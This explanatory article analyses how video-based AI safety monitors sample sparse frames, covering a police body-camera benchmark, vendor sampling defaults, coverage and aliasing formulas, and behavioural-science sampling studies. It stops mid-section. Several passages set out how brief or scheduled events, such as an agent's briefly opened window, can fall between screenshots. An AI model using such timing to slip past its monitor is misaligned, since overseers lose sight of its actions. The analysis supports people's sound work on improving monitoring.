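# Sparse frame sampling and missed events in video-based AI safety monitoring

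## How video monitors reduce a recording to frames

A video monitor is an AI system that checks a recording or live feed for harmful actions and flags any it finds. Platforms run monitors on clips that users upload, and can also run them on clips made by video generators. Police departments have begun to use AI tools on camera footage. Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, can run a monitor on a recording of the agent's screen, and makers of robots and driverless cars can do the same with footage from the machine's cameras. A related system, the evaluator, scores a recording, for example on whether an agent did its task. An evaluator that works from a handful of screenshots has much the same limits as a monitor.

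Few video monitors process every frame of a recording. A camera commonly records 30 frames per second (fps), but the monitor's model often receives only one or two of these each second. Whether the missing frames matter depends on how long harmful actions last and what evidence they leave behind.

### The body-camera study

*EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on real footage from police body cameras. According to Princeton Engineering's September 2026 article *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*, the team collected 185 hours of publicly available recordings from police in Washington, D.C., California, Illinois and Texas. Thirty-three students labelled clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute, noting whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical attention. The team then ran 12 models on the benchmark,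 including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 4.1. On one-minute clips, the most accurate models were right roughly 77% of the time and the least accurate 11%.

The one-in-four failure rate in Princeton's summary is for the best of the twelve models. The models Princeton names are also fairly old, released in 2025 or earlier. The team did not test the specialised products that police departments already use. Chung, a co-first author, said that even 95% accuracy would be too low to deploy a model in a task with stakes like these. Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues single out "Weapon Out" as one of the difficult actions, which even Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted poorly.

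Olga Russakovsky, who led the research, attributes the models' errors to their training on staged, well-lit, clear video, whereas body-camera footage is grainy, blurry and fast-moving. Neither her explanation nor the paper's abstract mentions frame sampling. Sampling may well explain only a small share of the errors, since handcuffs stay on and an officer who draws a gun usually keeps it out for more than a second, so one frame per second would normally catch both.

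Still, an accuracy of 77% doesn't distinguish between different causes of error. A model may overlook a drawn gun because no frame it received showed the gun, or because it failed to recognise the gun in a frame that did. Other actions can be identified only from the order of the frames, which a model may ignore even when it has all the right ones. Fast repeated movements can look slow, or vanish, when frames are sampled too rarely. These problems need different remedies: extra frames help if the gun was never in the input, but will probably do little for a model that cannot make out a gun in a blurry picture.

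### From recording to verdict

An hour of body-camera footage recorded at 30 fps contains 108,000 frames. Most of them probably show nothing of interest. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that long stretches of routine activity separate the key events in first-person footage.

Software first has to decode the file, because video formats store most frames as changes from their neighbours and a model needs complete pictures. It then selects frames, usually at even intervals. AWS's *How to decide between Amazon Rekognition image and video API* describes these steps for Rekognition, Amazon's cloud service for moderating images and video. A customer uploads the file, the service decodes it and extracts two frames per second, or 7,200 for our hour of footage, and an image classifier checks each frame.

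The next step is resizing. Amazon's Nova models, which take video and text and answer in text, resize every frame to a square of 672 by 672 pixels, according to AWS's *Video understanding*. This distorts widescreen frames and makes small objects in them smaller. AWS adds that a 4K recording should give the same results as a Full HD one, and a 60 fps recording the same as a 30 fps one, since the model takes at most one frame per second from either. A department would therefore gain nothing at this step by buying cameras with higher resolution or frame rates.

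A vision-language model such as Nova then converts each picture into tokens, the units in which it processes text and images and by which providers charge. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude divides an image into blocks of 28 by 28 pixels and turns each block into one token, so an image $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high becomes $\lceil w/28 \rceil \times \lceil h/28 \rceil$ tokens. A Full HD screenshot comes to 69 × 39, or 2,691 tokens. Nova uses 288 tokens for each of its small squares.

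In the last step the model produces its output, and systems differ a good deal in how they do this. A vision-language model can receive all the chosen frames at once, together with a question such as whether an officer drew a weapon, and reply in words. Rekognition's classifier checks each frame separately, and the service returns a list of labels, each with a confidence score and a timestamp. These labels then have to be combined into one decision. Stream, a company that sells moderation tools to app developers, applies the strictest action triggered by any of the video's frames or its speech, according to its *Video Moderation*. One bad frame is therefore enough to trigger action against the video, provided the frame is in the sample and the classifier recognises what it shows.

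AWS filters Rekognition's video output to remove noisy false alarms, which may also remove some very short events. A natural way to build such a filter would be to discard labels that only a single frame supports. If AWS's filter works this way, it could discard an event that appears in just one sampled frame.

### Why monitors sample

Monitors sample frames to reduce cost, and vision-language models also have a hard limit on input. Google's *Video understanding*, the official guide for its Gemini models, lists 258 tokens per frame, or 66 at low resolution. At the higher rate, all 108,000 frames of the hour would take about 28 million tokens. Gemini models with a context window of one million tokens (the amount a model can take in at once) could hold less than a twentieth of that. Sampling one frame per second reduces the hour to 3,600 frames and about 930,000 tokens, and the soundtrack adds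 another 115,000. That roughly fills the window, so Google limits high-resolution video to one hour. The limit at low resolution is three hours. For a recording of a given length, using more tokens per frame leaves room for fewer frames.

Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so a Full HD screenshot costs about one cent. Checking one hour of one agent's screen would cost around $39 at one frame per second, and around $1,160 if the monitor checked every frame of a 30 fps recording.

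Simple image classifiers are cheaper, but their cost also rises with the number of frames. In an AWS comparison of two ways to moderate 200 videos totaling 4,271 minutes, sending individual frames to the image service cost $676.80 at two frames per second and $338.40 at one, including computing. Sending every frame of 30 fps video would raise the image fees alone from $513 at two frames per second to about $7,700. AWS notes that longer intervals between samples risk missing inappropriate content.

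### Fixed rates and frame budgets

There are two common ways to decide how many frames to take. Under a fixed rate, the system takes, say, one frame per second however long the video is. The sampling interval (the time between two consecutive frames that the model receives) stays the same, and the amount of processing grows with the length of the recording. Under a fixed frame budget, the system spreads at most a set number of frames over the whole video. This limits the processing, but longer videos have longer intervals between frames.

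Many systems combine the two. With a rate of $r$ frames per second, a budget of $N$ frames and a video of $T$ seconds, the interval is

$$\Delta = \max\left(\frac{1}{r},\ \frac{T}{N}\right).$$

The first version of Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Pro samples video at 1 fps up to a limit of 960 frames, which it reaches at exactly 16 minutes. For longer videos, the interval between frames increases to 1.9 seconds for a half-hour video, 3.75 seconds for an hour, and 5.6 seconds for an hour and a half. (AWS's table lists lower rates for the two longest videos, but those do not match the 960 frames in the same table.) A two-second action will appear in at least one frame of a ten-minute clip. In a 90-minute recording, it can fall entirely between two frames, and the chance of that depends on how its length compares with the interval. AWS recommends keeping videos with a lot of motion under 16 minutes.

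A limit on the number of frames makes a quoted frame rate less informative than it looks. *Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about very brief events, and most models were run at "1 fps". However, models that receive video as a series of pictures were limited to 64 frames, spread evenly over any video longer than 64 seconds. The interval between frames is therefore 2.8 seconds on a three-minute video and almost nine seconds on the longest video, which lasts 560 seconds. GPT-5.4 was given at most 50 frames, which makes the interval on these videos even longer. The paper documents these settings carefully, but a reader who saw only "1 fps" in a results table would overestimate how often the longer videos were sampled.

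One way to avoid the stretching is to cut the recording into pieces and process each separately. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) describes a body-camera system that does this, developed with members of the Rochester police in New York State. A model processes every 30-second window of picture and sound, and the system stores the output in a searchable database. When an officer asks a question, an agent searches for likely windows and runs the model on them again before citing them. An hour of footage takes 120 model calls on the first pass, and each minute gets the same amount of processing however long the recording is. The re-check covers only the windows that the search retrieves, and the search relies on the model's first-pass output.

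### Current defaults

Gemini samples video at one frame per second by default, and Google warns that this may miss details in videos with rapid motion or quick scene changes. Developers can set a different rate. In several recent Flash models, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, they can also switch on an "agentic" mode, in which the model moves around the timeline and adjusts frame rate and resolution to suit the question. According to PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens*, Google's intended uses for this mode include finding split-second changes that sampling at one frame per second misses.

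Amazon's documentation for the newer Nova 2 Lite is inconsistent. The text of AWS's *Multimodal understanding* describes the same 960-frame budget as before, but the table below it shows the model taking 1,200 frames from a 20-minute video and 2,700 from a 45-minute one, which would mean there is no such budget. For a 45-minute recording, the model samples a frame every 2.8 seconds if the text is right, or every second if the table is.

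Claude does not accept video. It accepts up to 600 still images per request (100 for models with a smaller context window) and uses only the first frame of an animation. Databricks' *Query vision models* gives a limit of 500 images per request for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on its platform. The developer of the monitor picks the frames for models like these, so there is no default to look up. Vercel's *Video input*, a guide for developers who use many models through one service, notes that extracted frames preserve neither sound nor motion.

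| System | Input | Default rate | Cap | Interval over one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, default mode (Google) | Video and sound | 1 fps | 1 hour at high resolution, 3 hours at low | 1 s |
| Nova Lite and Pro, version 1 (AWS) | Video | 1 fps | 960 frames | 3.75 s |
| Nova 2 Lite (AWS) | Video, no sound | 1 fps | 960 frames in the text, more in the table | 3.75 s or 1 s |
| Rekognition video moderation (AWS) | Video | 2 fps | None given | 0.5 s |
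| Claude (Anthropic) | Still images | Developer decides | 600 images per request | 6 s in a single request |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Databricks) | Still images | Developer decides | 500 images per request | 7.2 s in a single request |

The last two rows assume that a developer covers the whole hour with one request. Splitting the hour across several requests shortens the interval between frames but costs more.

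Robots and vehicles tend to need higher sampling rates. *Video Understanding*, a third-party guide to running NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2 on driving footage and other video, uses 4 fps by default and notes that higher rates take more memory and slow the model down.

Marketing language can obscure how few frames a service analyzes. Stream's *AI Video File Moderation* describes a service that runs on Rekognition and offers "frame-by-frame" analysis. At Rekognition's two frames per second, the service would analyze one in fifteen frames of an ordinary 30 fps upload.

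### The argument about unseen harm

The worry about sparse sampling can be put as an argument with four premises.

1. A monitor receives only some of a recording's frames.
2. Some harmful actions are shorter than the gaps between those frames.
3. Nothing else in the record reveals those actions.
4. Standard test scores would not expose the failure.

If all four hold, a monitor can miss a whole class of harmful actions and still do well on its tests, leaving the people who run it with no reason to suspect a problem.

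The documentation above more or less establishes the first premise. It could fail for a short clip, where a developer can afford every frame.

There is suggestive evidence for the second. Liu and colleagues timed 609 brief events that the answers to their questions depended on. The median length was 0.54 seconds, and 88% lasted a second or less. The videos include screen recordings and AI-generated clips as well as ordinary footage. But the team deliberately looked for brief events, and most of those they found are harmless, such as lightning, ball games and birds. The audit shows that a half-second event can determine what happened in a video, but it doesn't show how often harmful actions are that short. The frequency probably varies by type of action, for example between a fistfight and a mouse click.

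The third premise looks the easiest to dispute. Many brief actions leave a visible trace in later frames. For example, handcuffs stay visible after they are put on, and a folder that an agent deletes is missing from later screenshots. Sound can also help if the model processes it. Gemini does and Nova does not, so a gunshot between two frames might reach only Gemini. An agent's activity log may also record a click that no screenshot shows. The third premise must hold for the same actions as the second, and there may be fairly few harmful actions that are very short and also leave no trace.

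The fourth premise concerns the tests. If most questions in a benchmark are about things that stay in view for ten seconds, a monitor that samples a frame every five seconds will score about as well as one that samples every half second. Missed events may also go unnoticed in ordinary use. AWS's *Video features* states that Rekognition customers' human moderators need only look at the timestamps the system flagged. If they do only that, nobody reviews the stretches where the system found nothing.

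## The chance that a brief event falls between frames

Simple arithmetic gives the chance that sampling misses a single brief event. Behavioural scientists faced the same problem long before video models existed, because they often check on an animal or a schoolchild at fixed moments instead of watching continuously, and they have measured what they miss by doing so.

### The coverage formula

Suppose a monitor receives one frame every $\Delta$ seconds and an event lasts $d$ seconds. Let $u$ be the time from the last frame before the event to the start of the event. If the event has nothing to do with the timing of the frames, $u$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to $\Delta$. The next frame comes $\Delta - u$ seconds after the event starts, and it shows the event only if the event is still going on, which requires $\Delta - u \le d$. When $d$ is shorter than $\Delta$, the starting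 points that satisfy this make up $d$ seconds out of every $\Delta$. When $d$ is at least $\Delta$, the event cannot fit between two frames. So

$$P(\text{at least one frame shows the event}) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{d}{\Delta}\right).$$

*Caved or Convinced* (2026), a paper on when video models defer to claims about a video, calls $d/\Delta$, the event's duration divided by the spacing between frames, the coverage ratio. Evenly spaced frames can miss an event if and only if this ratio is below 1.

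The brief events that Liu and colleagues timed had a median length of 0.54 seconds. At one frame per second, an event of that length has a 46% chance of falling between frames.

A frame budget can make a brief event much more likely to be missed. If a model receives 64 frames from a 30-minute recording, the frames are about 28 seconds apart, and a two-second event has a 7% chance of appearing in one. At one frame per second, the same event would always appear. Doubling the budget to 128 frames raises the chance to only 14%, and 900 frames are needed to guarantee that the event appears. With the 960-frame budget of Amazon's first Nova models, a two-second event is certain to appear in a half-hour video but has only a 36% chance in a 90-minute one.

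Some verdicts need more than one frame. An event must last at least $2\Delta$ to guarantee two frames, and at least $k\Delta$ to guarantee $k$ frames. If its length $d$ is between $\Delta$ and $2\Delta$, sampling always catches one frame and catches a second with probability $d/\Delta - 1$. Amazon's Rekognition takes a frame every half second, so it always gets at least one frame of a 0.54-second event, but it gets a second only 8% of the time. If its noise filter discards labels that only one frame supports, it would discard 92% of such events after sampling had caught them.

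When event lengths vary, using the average length in the formula can underestimate the chance of a miss. Suppose half of the events last 0.1 seconds and half last 1.9 seconds. The average is one second, so at one frame per second the formula predicts no misses. The frames actually capture all of the long events but only a tenth of the short ones, or 55% overall. The extra length of the long events raises the average without making the short ones any easier to capture.

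A similar calculation applies to a system that monitors in bursts. Yau, Yip and colleagues analyse a sensor that is on for $q$ seconds out of every $p$ in *Quality of Monitoring of Stochastic Events by Periodic & Proportional-Share Scheduling*. They show that what it captures depends on the period $p$ as well as on the share of time $q/p$. For simple detection, this is because the sensor catches an event lasting $d$ seconds if the event starts while the sensor is on or up to $d$ seconds before it comes on. The chance of detection is therefore $(q+d)/p$, up to a maximum of 1. Setting $q$ to zero gives the formula for single frames.

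This affects how a developer allocates, say, 30 frames per half minute. Thirty consecutive frames from a 30 fps camera make a one-second burst, which catches our 0.54-second event about 5% of the time. The same frames spaced one second apart catch it 54% of the time. Bursts show movement, but they are a poor use of frames for finding a brief event.

### What the formula assumes

The most important assumption is that the event's timing is random relative to the frames. This is usually safe for a street camera, since people on the street don't know when the software takes a frame. It is less safe for a recording of a computer agent. If the monitor receives only screenshots taken at the end of each action, a dialog box that opens and closes during an action will be absent from all of them, so the chance of a miss is 100% whatever the average interval between screenshots. Events that repeat at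 regular intervals can also break the assumption.

The formula also assumes that any single frame taken during the event would be enough to reveal it, but often only part of an action is recognisable. If a scuffle lasts two seconds but the blow is visible for a third of a second, $d$ should be a third of a second for a monitor meant to detect the blow.

An action that leaves a visible trace is more likely to be detectable in the sampled frames than its duration suggests. With a frame every 28 seconds, the chance of sampling a three-second handcuffing is only 11%, but handcuffs that stay in view for 28 seconds will certainly appear. The chance depends on how long evidence of the event is visible, which is no longer than the event itself if it leaves nothing behind.

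The formula gives only coverage, the share of events that appear in the sampled frames. A model can still misread those frames, so coverage is an upper limit on the detection rate for events that can only be detected visually.

### Even spacing or random frames

Some systems choose frames at random. If each of $N$ frames comes from an independent random moment in a video of $L$ seconds, each has a chance of $1 - d/L$ of missing the event. The chance that all of them miss is

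$$\left(1 - \frac{d}{L}\right)^N.$$

When $N$ frames are evenly spaced over a video of length $L$, the interval between them is $\Delta = L/N$. Even spacing and random choice both put an average of $d/\Delta$ frames inside an event of length $d$. But random choice sometimes puts two or three frames inside the same short event, so it must miss the event more often to have the same average. Even spacing is therefore at least as good for catching one event at a random time.

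The difference between even spacing and random sampling is largest when the event is about as long as the interval between evenly spaced frames. At $d = \Delta$, evenly spaced frames always catch the event, while $N$ frames chosen at random miss it with probability $(1 - 1/N)^N$, which is close to $1/e$, or 37%, unless $N$ is very small.

A compromise is to divide the video into $N$ equal segments and take one frame at a random moment in each. For an event no longer than a segment, the chance of a miss is then $1 - x + x^3/6$, where $x = d/\Delta$.

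| Length of event | Miss, even spacing | Miss, one random frame per segment | Miss, fully random frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1\Delta$ | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| $0.5\Delta$ | 50% | 52% | 61% |
| $\Delta$ | 0% | 17% | 37% |
| $2\Delta$ | 0% | 0% | 14% |

For very short events, it hardly matters whether frames are evenly spaced or chosen at random. With 64 frames from a 30-minute video, even spacing misses a two-second event 92.9% of the time and random sampling misses it 93.1% of the time. Sampling more frames would help catch these events. Random sampling can also miss longer events because it leaves some wide gaps. The longest gap in that video would average more than two minutes, compared with 28 seconds under even spacing.

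*Test-Time Temporal Sampling for Efficient MLLM Video Understanding* (2025) proposes drawing several random sets of frames from the same video, and argues that repeated draws pick up rare events and make missed key frames less of a problem than in fixed sampling. This is right if the alternative is to process the same fixed frames repeatedly, which adds no coverage. But it isn't a fair comparison of even and random spacing, since four random sets of 16 frames use up to 64 different frames. Sixty-four evenly spaced frames would catch a single event at least as often, and a developer could still divide them into four sets of 16. A better reason for some randomness is that events that recur at regular intervals can fall between evenly spaced frames every time.

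### Several events in one recording

A harmful act may happen more than once, which gives the monitor more opportunities to catch it. If each event has probability $p$ of appearing in a sampled frame, and the events happen at unrelated times, then the chance of catching at least one of $n$ events is $1 - (1-p)^n$. The chance of catching all of them is $p^n$.

When three 0.54-second events are sampled at one frame per second, the sampled frames capture at least one event 90% of the time but all three only 16% of the time. In the half-hour recording with 64 frames, the chance of capturing at least one of three two-second events is 20%. That chance rises above 50% only when there are at least ten such events.

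The same sampling rate can therefore be adequate for one job and useless for another. Repetition helps a great deal if a single flag leads a person to review the whole recording, but not if someone needs a full count or if the act, such as a deletion or a blow, happens only once. It also doesn't help much with questions about sequence. *Caved or Convinced* points out that a model needs a frame of each event to tell from the frames which came first. If two 0.54-second events occur at unrelated times, sampling one frame per second captures both only 29% of the time.

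If three events occur within the length of one sampling interval, at most one frame can fall among them, so the sample cannot show all three.

Someone who knows roughly how long the events last can estimate how many occurred, including those the monitor missed. If a monitor that samples one frame per second finds 27 events of about 0.54 seconds each in a week of footage, the true number is probably around 50, but this estimate can't be used to locate the other 23.

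### Momentary time sampling in behavioural research

Behavioural scientists call their version of this method momentary time sampling, instantaneous sampling or pinpoint sampling. The observer notes what the subject is doing at preset moments, for example every 30 seconds, and ignores everything in between. To find out what this misses, researchers compare the samples with a continuous record of the same period.

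Tacha, Vohs and Iverson (1985), in *A Comparison of Interval and Continuous Sampling Methods for Behavioral Observations*, recorded individual sandhill cranes in Nebraska continuously during 327 periods of 20 minutes and sorted their actions into 34 behaviours. A computer program then sampled each bird's behaviour every 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 or 60 seconds. Samples a minute apart missed four of the 34 behaviours entirely when drawn from all 327 periods, and nine when drawn from a random subset of 97 periods.

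The nine behaviours made up only 0.1% of the birds' time, or about two minutes out of 32 hours, so samples a minute apart should land in them only about twice in total. All nine were forms of aggression or courtship. Tacha and colleagues remark that missing them would make little difference to an estimate of how much energy cranes use, but a study of the birds' social relationships would lose behaviour essential to forming pairs. Safety monitoring is usually more like the study of social relationships, since the acts a monitor looks for may take up a tiny share of the recording.

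A behaviour disappears from the data only if the samples miss every instance of it. In the crane data, cutting the number of periods from 327 to 97 reduced the number of instances and so roughly doubled the number of behaviours that the samples missed.

Tacha and colleagues advise continuous observation for behaviours that are rare or that last less than twice the sampling interval on average. By the formula, a behaviour only has to last one interval to be caught once, but they also wanted to compare groups of birds, which is harder. Adults and juveniles differed significantly on seven courtship behaviours in the continuous record, but on none of them in samples taken every ten seconds.

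A more recent study, *A methodological approach to compare continuous and instantaneous sampling* (Manfrè, Battini and colleagues, 2024), analysed video of ten cows in the two hours after each gave birth. It compared continuous observation with samples taken at intervals from 30 seconds to 10 minutes. The cows spent almost a third of the time licking their calves, and even samples ten minutes apart measured this fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84 to the continuous record. Calls lasted 1.8 seconds on average, and even samples 30 seconds apart measured them poorly. At that interval, the formula gives only a 6% chance that a sample lands in a call of that length.

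One cow nursed her calf once, for 25 seconds. Sampling every 30 seconds caught this, but sampling at longer intervals did not. The formula gives an 83% chance of catching the bout at 30 seconds and 42% at one minute, so the result is unsurprising, though a single bout is hardly a test. Two cows were visibly restless at some point, but sampling missed this at every interval. The misses at all seven intervals count as one, because Manfrè and colleagues made the longer-interval data by removing samples from the 30-second data.

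Scientists use momentary time sampling, even though it easily misses brief behaviours, mostly because it is a good way to measure what share of the time a behaviour takes up. If a child is out of her seat for 10% of a lesson, each moment chosen without regard to her behaviour has a 10% chance of falling when she is out of it, whether the episodes are long or short. Saudargas and Zanolli (1990), in *Momentary Time Sampling as an Estimate of Percentage Time*, tested this in 22 paired classroom observations. Sampling every 15 seconds gave percentages close to the true ones, but tended to miss behaviours that were both infrequent and short. *Momentary and Partial Interval Time Sampling*, a reply to a 1990 article by Harrop, Daniels and Foulkes, defends the method on these grounds and attributes the large errors in some studies to too few observations.

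But an unbiased average can hide many misses. Brereton, Tuke and Fernandez (2022), in *A simulated comparison of behavioural observation sampling methods*, simulated a three-second behaviour that took up 0.5% of the time. With samples 500 seconds apart, the average error was only 0.2 percentage points, but 95% of the estimates ranged from zero, where no sample caught the behaviour, to 12.5%, the result of one sighting in eight samples. The average error was small because the many estimates of zero roughly offset the few that were far too high. With samples five seconds apart, the estimates stayed between 0.3% and 0.8%.

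*Interval Sampling Methods and Measurement Error* (Wirth, Slaven and Taylor, 2014) reports the most thorough simulation. The researchers placed events of 1 to 256 seconds at random in observation periods of one to eight hours, sampled them at intervals of 15 to 450 seconds, and repeated the simulation up to 100 times. Because a computer did the observing, the errors came only from sampling and not from people overlooking or misjudging events.

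Errors were smallest when the interval was no longer than the event and grew appreciably once the interval was longer, which is the same threshold as in the coverage formula. Wirth and colleagues conclude that any rule of thumb about the interval alone will mislead, and they list earlier recommendations with conflicting limits of 60, 120 and 240 seconds. A rule that one frame per second is enough would also be based on the interval alone.

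They also report that momentary sampling somewhat underestimates behaviours that take up little time, which seems to contradict the claim that it has no bias. This is probably because they looked at the median error. When a behaviour is rare and brief, the typical sample contains none of it, so the median is too low even if the average is right. For a monitor, the median is arguably more useful because it reflects the usual result for a single recording.

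Wirth and colleagues simulated only events that fell at random times, and they say it is unclear how other patterns would change the errors. They also note that researchers have not thoroughly evaluated sampling at random moments, so the behavioural literature offers little evidence on whether random frames do better or worse in practice.

Counting events is harder than detecting them. Suen and Ary, in *Variables influencing one-zero and instantaneous time sampling outcomes*, show that momentary samples can give correct counts when the interval between them meets specific requirements. This should roughly mean that the interval has to be short enough to catch both the shortest event and the shortest pause between events. Otherwise, two blows in quick succession will look like one.

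Behavioural scientists have another method for recording rare, brief acts. In partial-interval recording, also called one-zero sampling, the observer marks an interval if the behaviour occurs at any point during it. In principle this misses nothing, but it greatly exaggerates how long behaviours last, by as much as 10,000% in some of the simulations by Wirth and colleagues. Brereton and colleagues generally prefer momentary sampling, but they suggest that one-zero sampling may still be the most useful technique for something like a courtship display that happens a few times a year, which is valuable to see but which a momentary sample may have minimal chance of recording. However, one-zero sampling requires the observer to watch the whole interval, so a video monitor could use it only by processing the frames that its developer wanted to skip.

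## Aliasing and repeated events

The coverage formula assumes that events are randomly timed. Events that repeat at regular intervals can break this assumption because they may stay in sync with a monitor that also samples at regular intervals. The monitor may then miss every repetition, or receive frames in which a fast movement looks slow. Engineers call this aliasing and usually explain it with the sampling theorem.

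### The sampling theorem

Claude Shannon's *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (1949) gives the classic statement of the sampling theorem. If a signal contains no frequencies above $W$ hertz (Hz, cycles per second), then samples $1/(2W)$ seconds apart determine it completely, including its values between samples. In video, the signal could be the brightness of one pixel over time, or the position of someone's hand.

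The intuition is that such a signal can't change much in less than half a cycle of its fastest component. To rebuild it, one places a pulse at each sample and adds the pulses up:

$$f(t) = \sum_{n} f\left(\frac{n}{2W}\right)\frac{\sin \pi(2Wt - n)}{\pi(2Wt - n)}.$$

Each pulse has its full height at its own sample and is zero at all the others, so the sum passes through every sample.

The theorem requires a signal with an upper frequency limit and an endless series of exact samples. The sampling rate should also be slightly above $2W$, since samples of a wave at exactly $W$ Hz can all land where it crosses zero.

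Engineers call half the sampling rate the Nyquist frequency, after Harry Nyquist, who studied a similar problem in telegraphy. At 1 fps it is 0.5 Hz, or one cycle every two seconds. The first Nova models sample an hour-long video once every 3.75 seconds, so the Nyquist frequency is one cycle every 7.5 seconds.

### How a fast movement comes to look slow

Suppose an arm swings back and forth 1.1 times a second, so that its position is $\cos(2\pi \cdot 1.1\,t)$. At 1 fps, frame $n$ shows it at time $t = n$, and

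$$\cos(2.2\pi n) = \cos(2\pi n + 0.2\pi n) = \cos(0.2\pi n).$$

An arm swinging at 0.1 Hz, or once every ten seconds, would be in the same positions. Without details such as motion blur, the two sets of frames would be identical and no model could tell them apart.

A movement that repeats at $f$ Hz, sampled at $s$ frames per second, looks like one at $|f - ks|$ Hz, where $k$ is the whole number that makes the result smallest.

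| True rate | Apparent rate at 1 fps | At 2 fps | At 5 fps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 Hz | 0.4 Hz | 0.4 Hz | 0.4 Hz |
| 0.9 Hz | 0.1 Hz | 0.9 Hz | 0.9 Hz |
| 1.1 Hz | 0.1 Hz | 0.9 Hz | 1.1 Hz |
| 3.1 Hz | 0.1 Hz | 0.9 Hz | 1.9 Hz |
| 10 Hz | Still | Still | Still |

Sparse sampling can also reverse the apparent direction of motion. A wheel that makes 0.9 of a turn forwards between frames looks as if it has made a tenth of a turn backwards. Escalators have the same problem because their steps all look alike. *The Escalator Problem* (2025), a paper on AI for accessibility, argues that one frame every five seconds makes detailed motion analysis nearly impossible.

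Aliasing matters when an action's harm depends on its speed, direction or number of repetitions. At 1 fps, frames of someone shaking a child 3.1 times a second show the same positions as frames of someone rocking the child once every ten seconds. A video that flashes ten times a second could trigger a seizure in a person with photosensitive epilepsy, but it looks steady at 1, 2 or 5 fps. Often, though, speed doesn't matter. A frame that shows a fist hitting a face is enough to raise a flag, however slow the beating appears.

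### When every frame misses

If a light is on for 0.2 seconds of every second, a monitor that samples at exactly 1 fps always captures it at the same point in its cycle. If the light is off in the first frame, it will be off in every later frame. The monitor therefore has an 80% chance of never capturing the light on, however long it records. In the other 20% of cases, the light is on in every frame and appears to burn steadily.

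If 60 frames were taken at independent random times, each would have an 80% chance of showing the light off, and the chance that all 60 would is $0.8^{60}$, or about 1.5 in a million. Both methods put a fifth of the frames in the lit part of the cycle on average, but with regular frames the first frame determines what the other 59 show.

At 2 fps, the monitor samples two points in the cycle, half a second apart, and still has a 60% chance of never capturing the light on. It needs 5 fps to guarantee a frame with the light on. Slowing down works better. With a frame every 1.1 seconds, each frame falls a tenth of a second later in the cycle than the one before, so any ten consecutive frames must include one with the light on. However, a light that flashed every 1.1 seconds would then be in step with the monitor and could be missed every time.

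A perfect lock also needs very regular timing. If the light flashed every 1.01 seconds, each frame at 1 fps would fall 0.01 seconds earlier in the light's cycle than the frame before. The light could appear dark in at most 81 frames in a row, and the chance of missing it for a full minute would be about 22%. People rarely keep time to within 1%, so a lock is unlikely to hide a person's repeated actions for long, but machines and scheduled software are that regular. If a program briefly opens a window once a minute and a monitor takes a screenshot once a minute, the monitor could miss the window all day.

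### Why irregular spacing helps

Astronomers have studied this problem closely because weather and daylight force them to observe stars at irregular times. *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram* (2017), a guide to a standard method for finding periodic signals in such data, explains that regular sampling creates exact copies of a signal's frequencies, shifted by whole multiples of the sampling rate, so a fast signal is indistinguishable from its slow copy. Irregular sampling turns these copies into something like random noise. According to *Irregular time series in astronomy and the use of the Lomb-Scargle periodogram* (2013), this drastically reduces aliasing.

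In one example from *Understanding the Lomb-Scargle Periodogram*, the periodogram recovers a star's 2.58-hour period from observations averaging a week apart. In a simulated example, it finds the right period even though the signal completes more than 250 cycles between even the closest pair of observations.

There is still a limit. If all the sampling times are whole multiples of $p$ seconds apart, for the largest possible $p$, the Nyquist frequency is $1/(2p)$. *Basics of Fourier Analysis for High-Energy Astronomy* (2022) notes that no such limit exists if the intervals have no common measure. But frames selected from a 30 fps video are always whole multiples of 1/30 of a second apart, so the limit is at most 15 Hz. If a light flashes in step with the camera, no selection of frames can reveal the flashing.

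To avoid repeatedly missing the light, frame times need to vary by a large part of its cycle. NASA's Kepler telescope observed one star about every 29.4 minutes, with variations of only around 50 milliseconds, and the data behave almost as if the spacing were regular. Likewise, moving each 1 fps frame by up to 50 milliseconds would still leave our light dark in every frame at least 70% of the time. Taking one frame at a random moment in each second, the compromise between even and random spacing from the previous section, varies the times enough. It reduces the chance of missing the light for a minute to 1.5 in a million and loses little coverage of single brief events.

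Sampling frames at irregular intervals makes a monitor much more likely to catch a repeated event at least once, but it may not help a model judge how fast the event repeats. Astronomers estimate this rate from irregular observations using a formula designed for that purpose, and they know exactly when they made each observation. A vision-language model would need at least the time of every frame, and it still might not use those times well.

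The standard remedy for aliasing is to filter out high frequencies before sampling, which in video would mean averaging neighbouring frames. A weapon visible in three of 30 frames would then appear at 10% strength in the averaged picture, so faint that a model could easily overlook it. Long exposures have a similar effect inside the camera, blurring fast changes instead of making them look slow. Software that simply keeps one frame in 30 applies no such filter.

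### How far the theorem applies to monitoring

A single brief event doesn't satisfy the theorem's main condition because, as Shannon notes, no signal can be strictly limited in both frequency and time. A flash that lasts $d$ seconds contains frequency $f$ with strength $|\sin(\pi f d)/(\pi f)|$, which shrinks as $f$ grows but never stays at zero. No finite frame rate can reconstruct the flash exactly, since its edges could lie anywhere between two frames.

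Sampling one frame every $d$ seconds is enough to detect an event that lasts $d$ seconds. Detection is far easier than reconstructing the video, because a monitor doesn't have to recover the exact moment when the event started or anything else between the frames.

Applying the theorem carelessly can also make a frame rate look safer than it is. A light that flashes sharply once a second contains many frequencies above 1 Hz, so the theorem does not justify sampling it at just over 2 fps. We have seen that at 2 fps the monitor can miss the light entirely. Detection depends on how long the light stays on.

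Shannon notes that an hour of 5 MHz television takes 36 billion numbers to specify in full, but that different signals can be equivalent to the person receiving them and successive television frames tend to be nearly identical. For a monitor that only has to detect whether someone drew a weapon, almost all the differences between videos are irrelevant. The sampling theorem is most useful when the verdict depends on the movement itself, as with shaking and rocking.

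### Two papers that invoke Nyquist

*EchoPrune* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to show a model more frames without giving it more tokens. The method might take 320 frames instead of 32, but keep only as many tokens as 32 full frames would use. It favours tokens that are relevant to the question and that the previous frame doesn't already predict.

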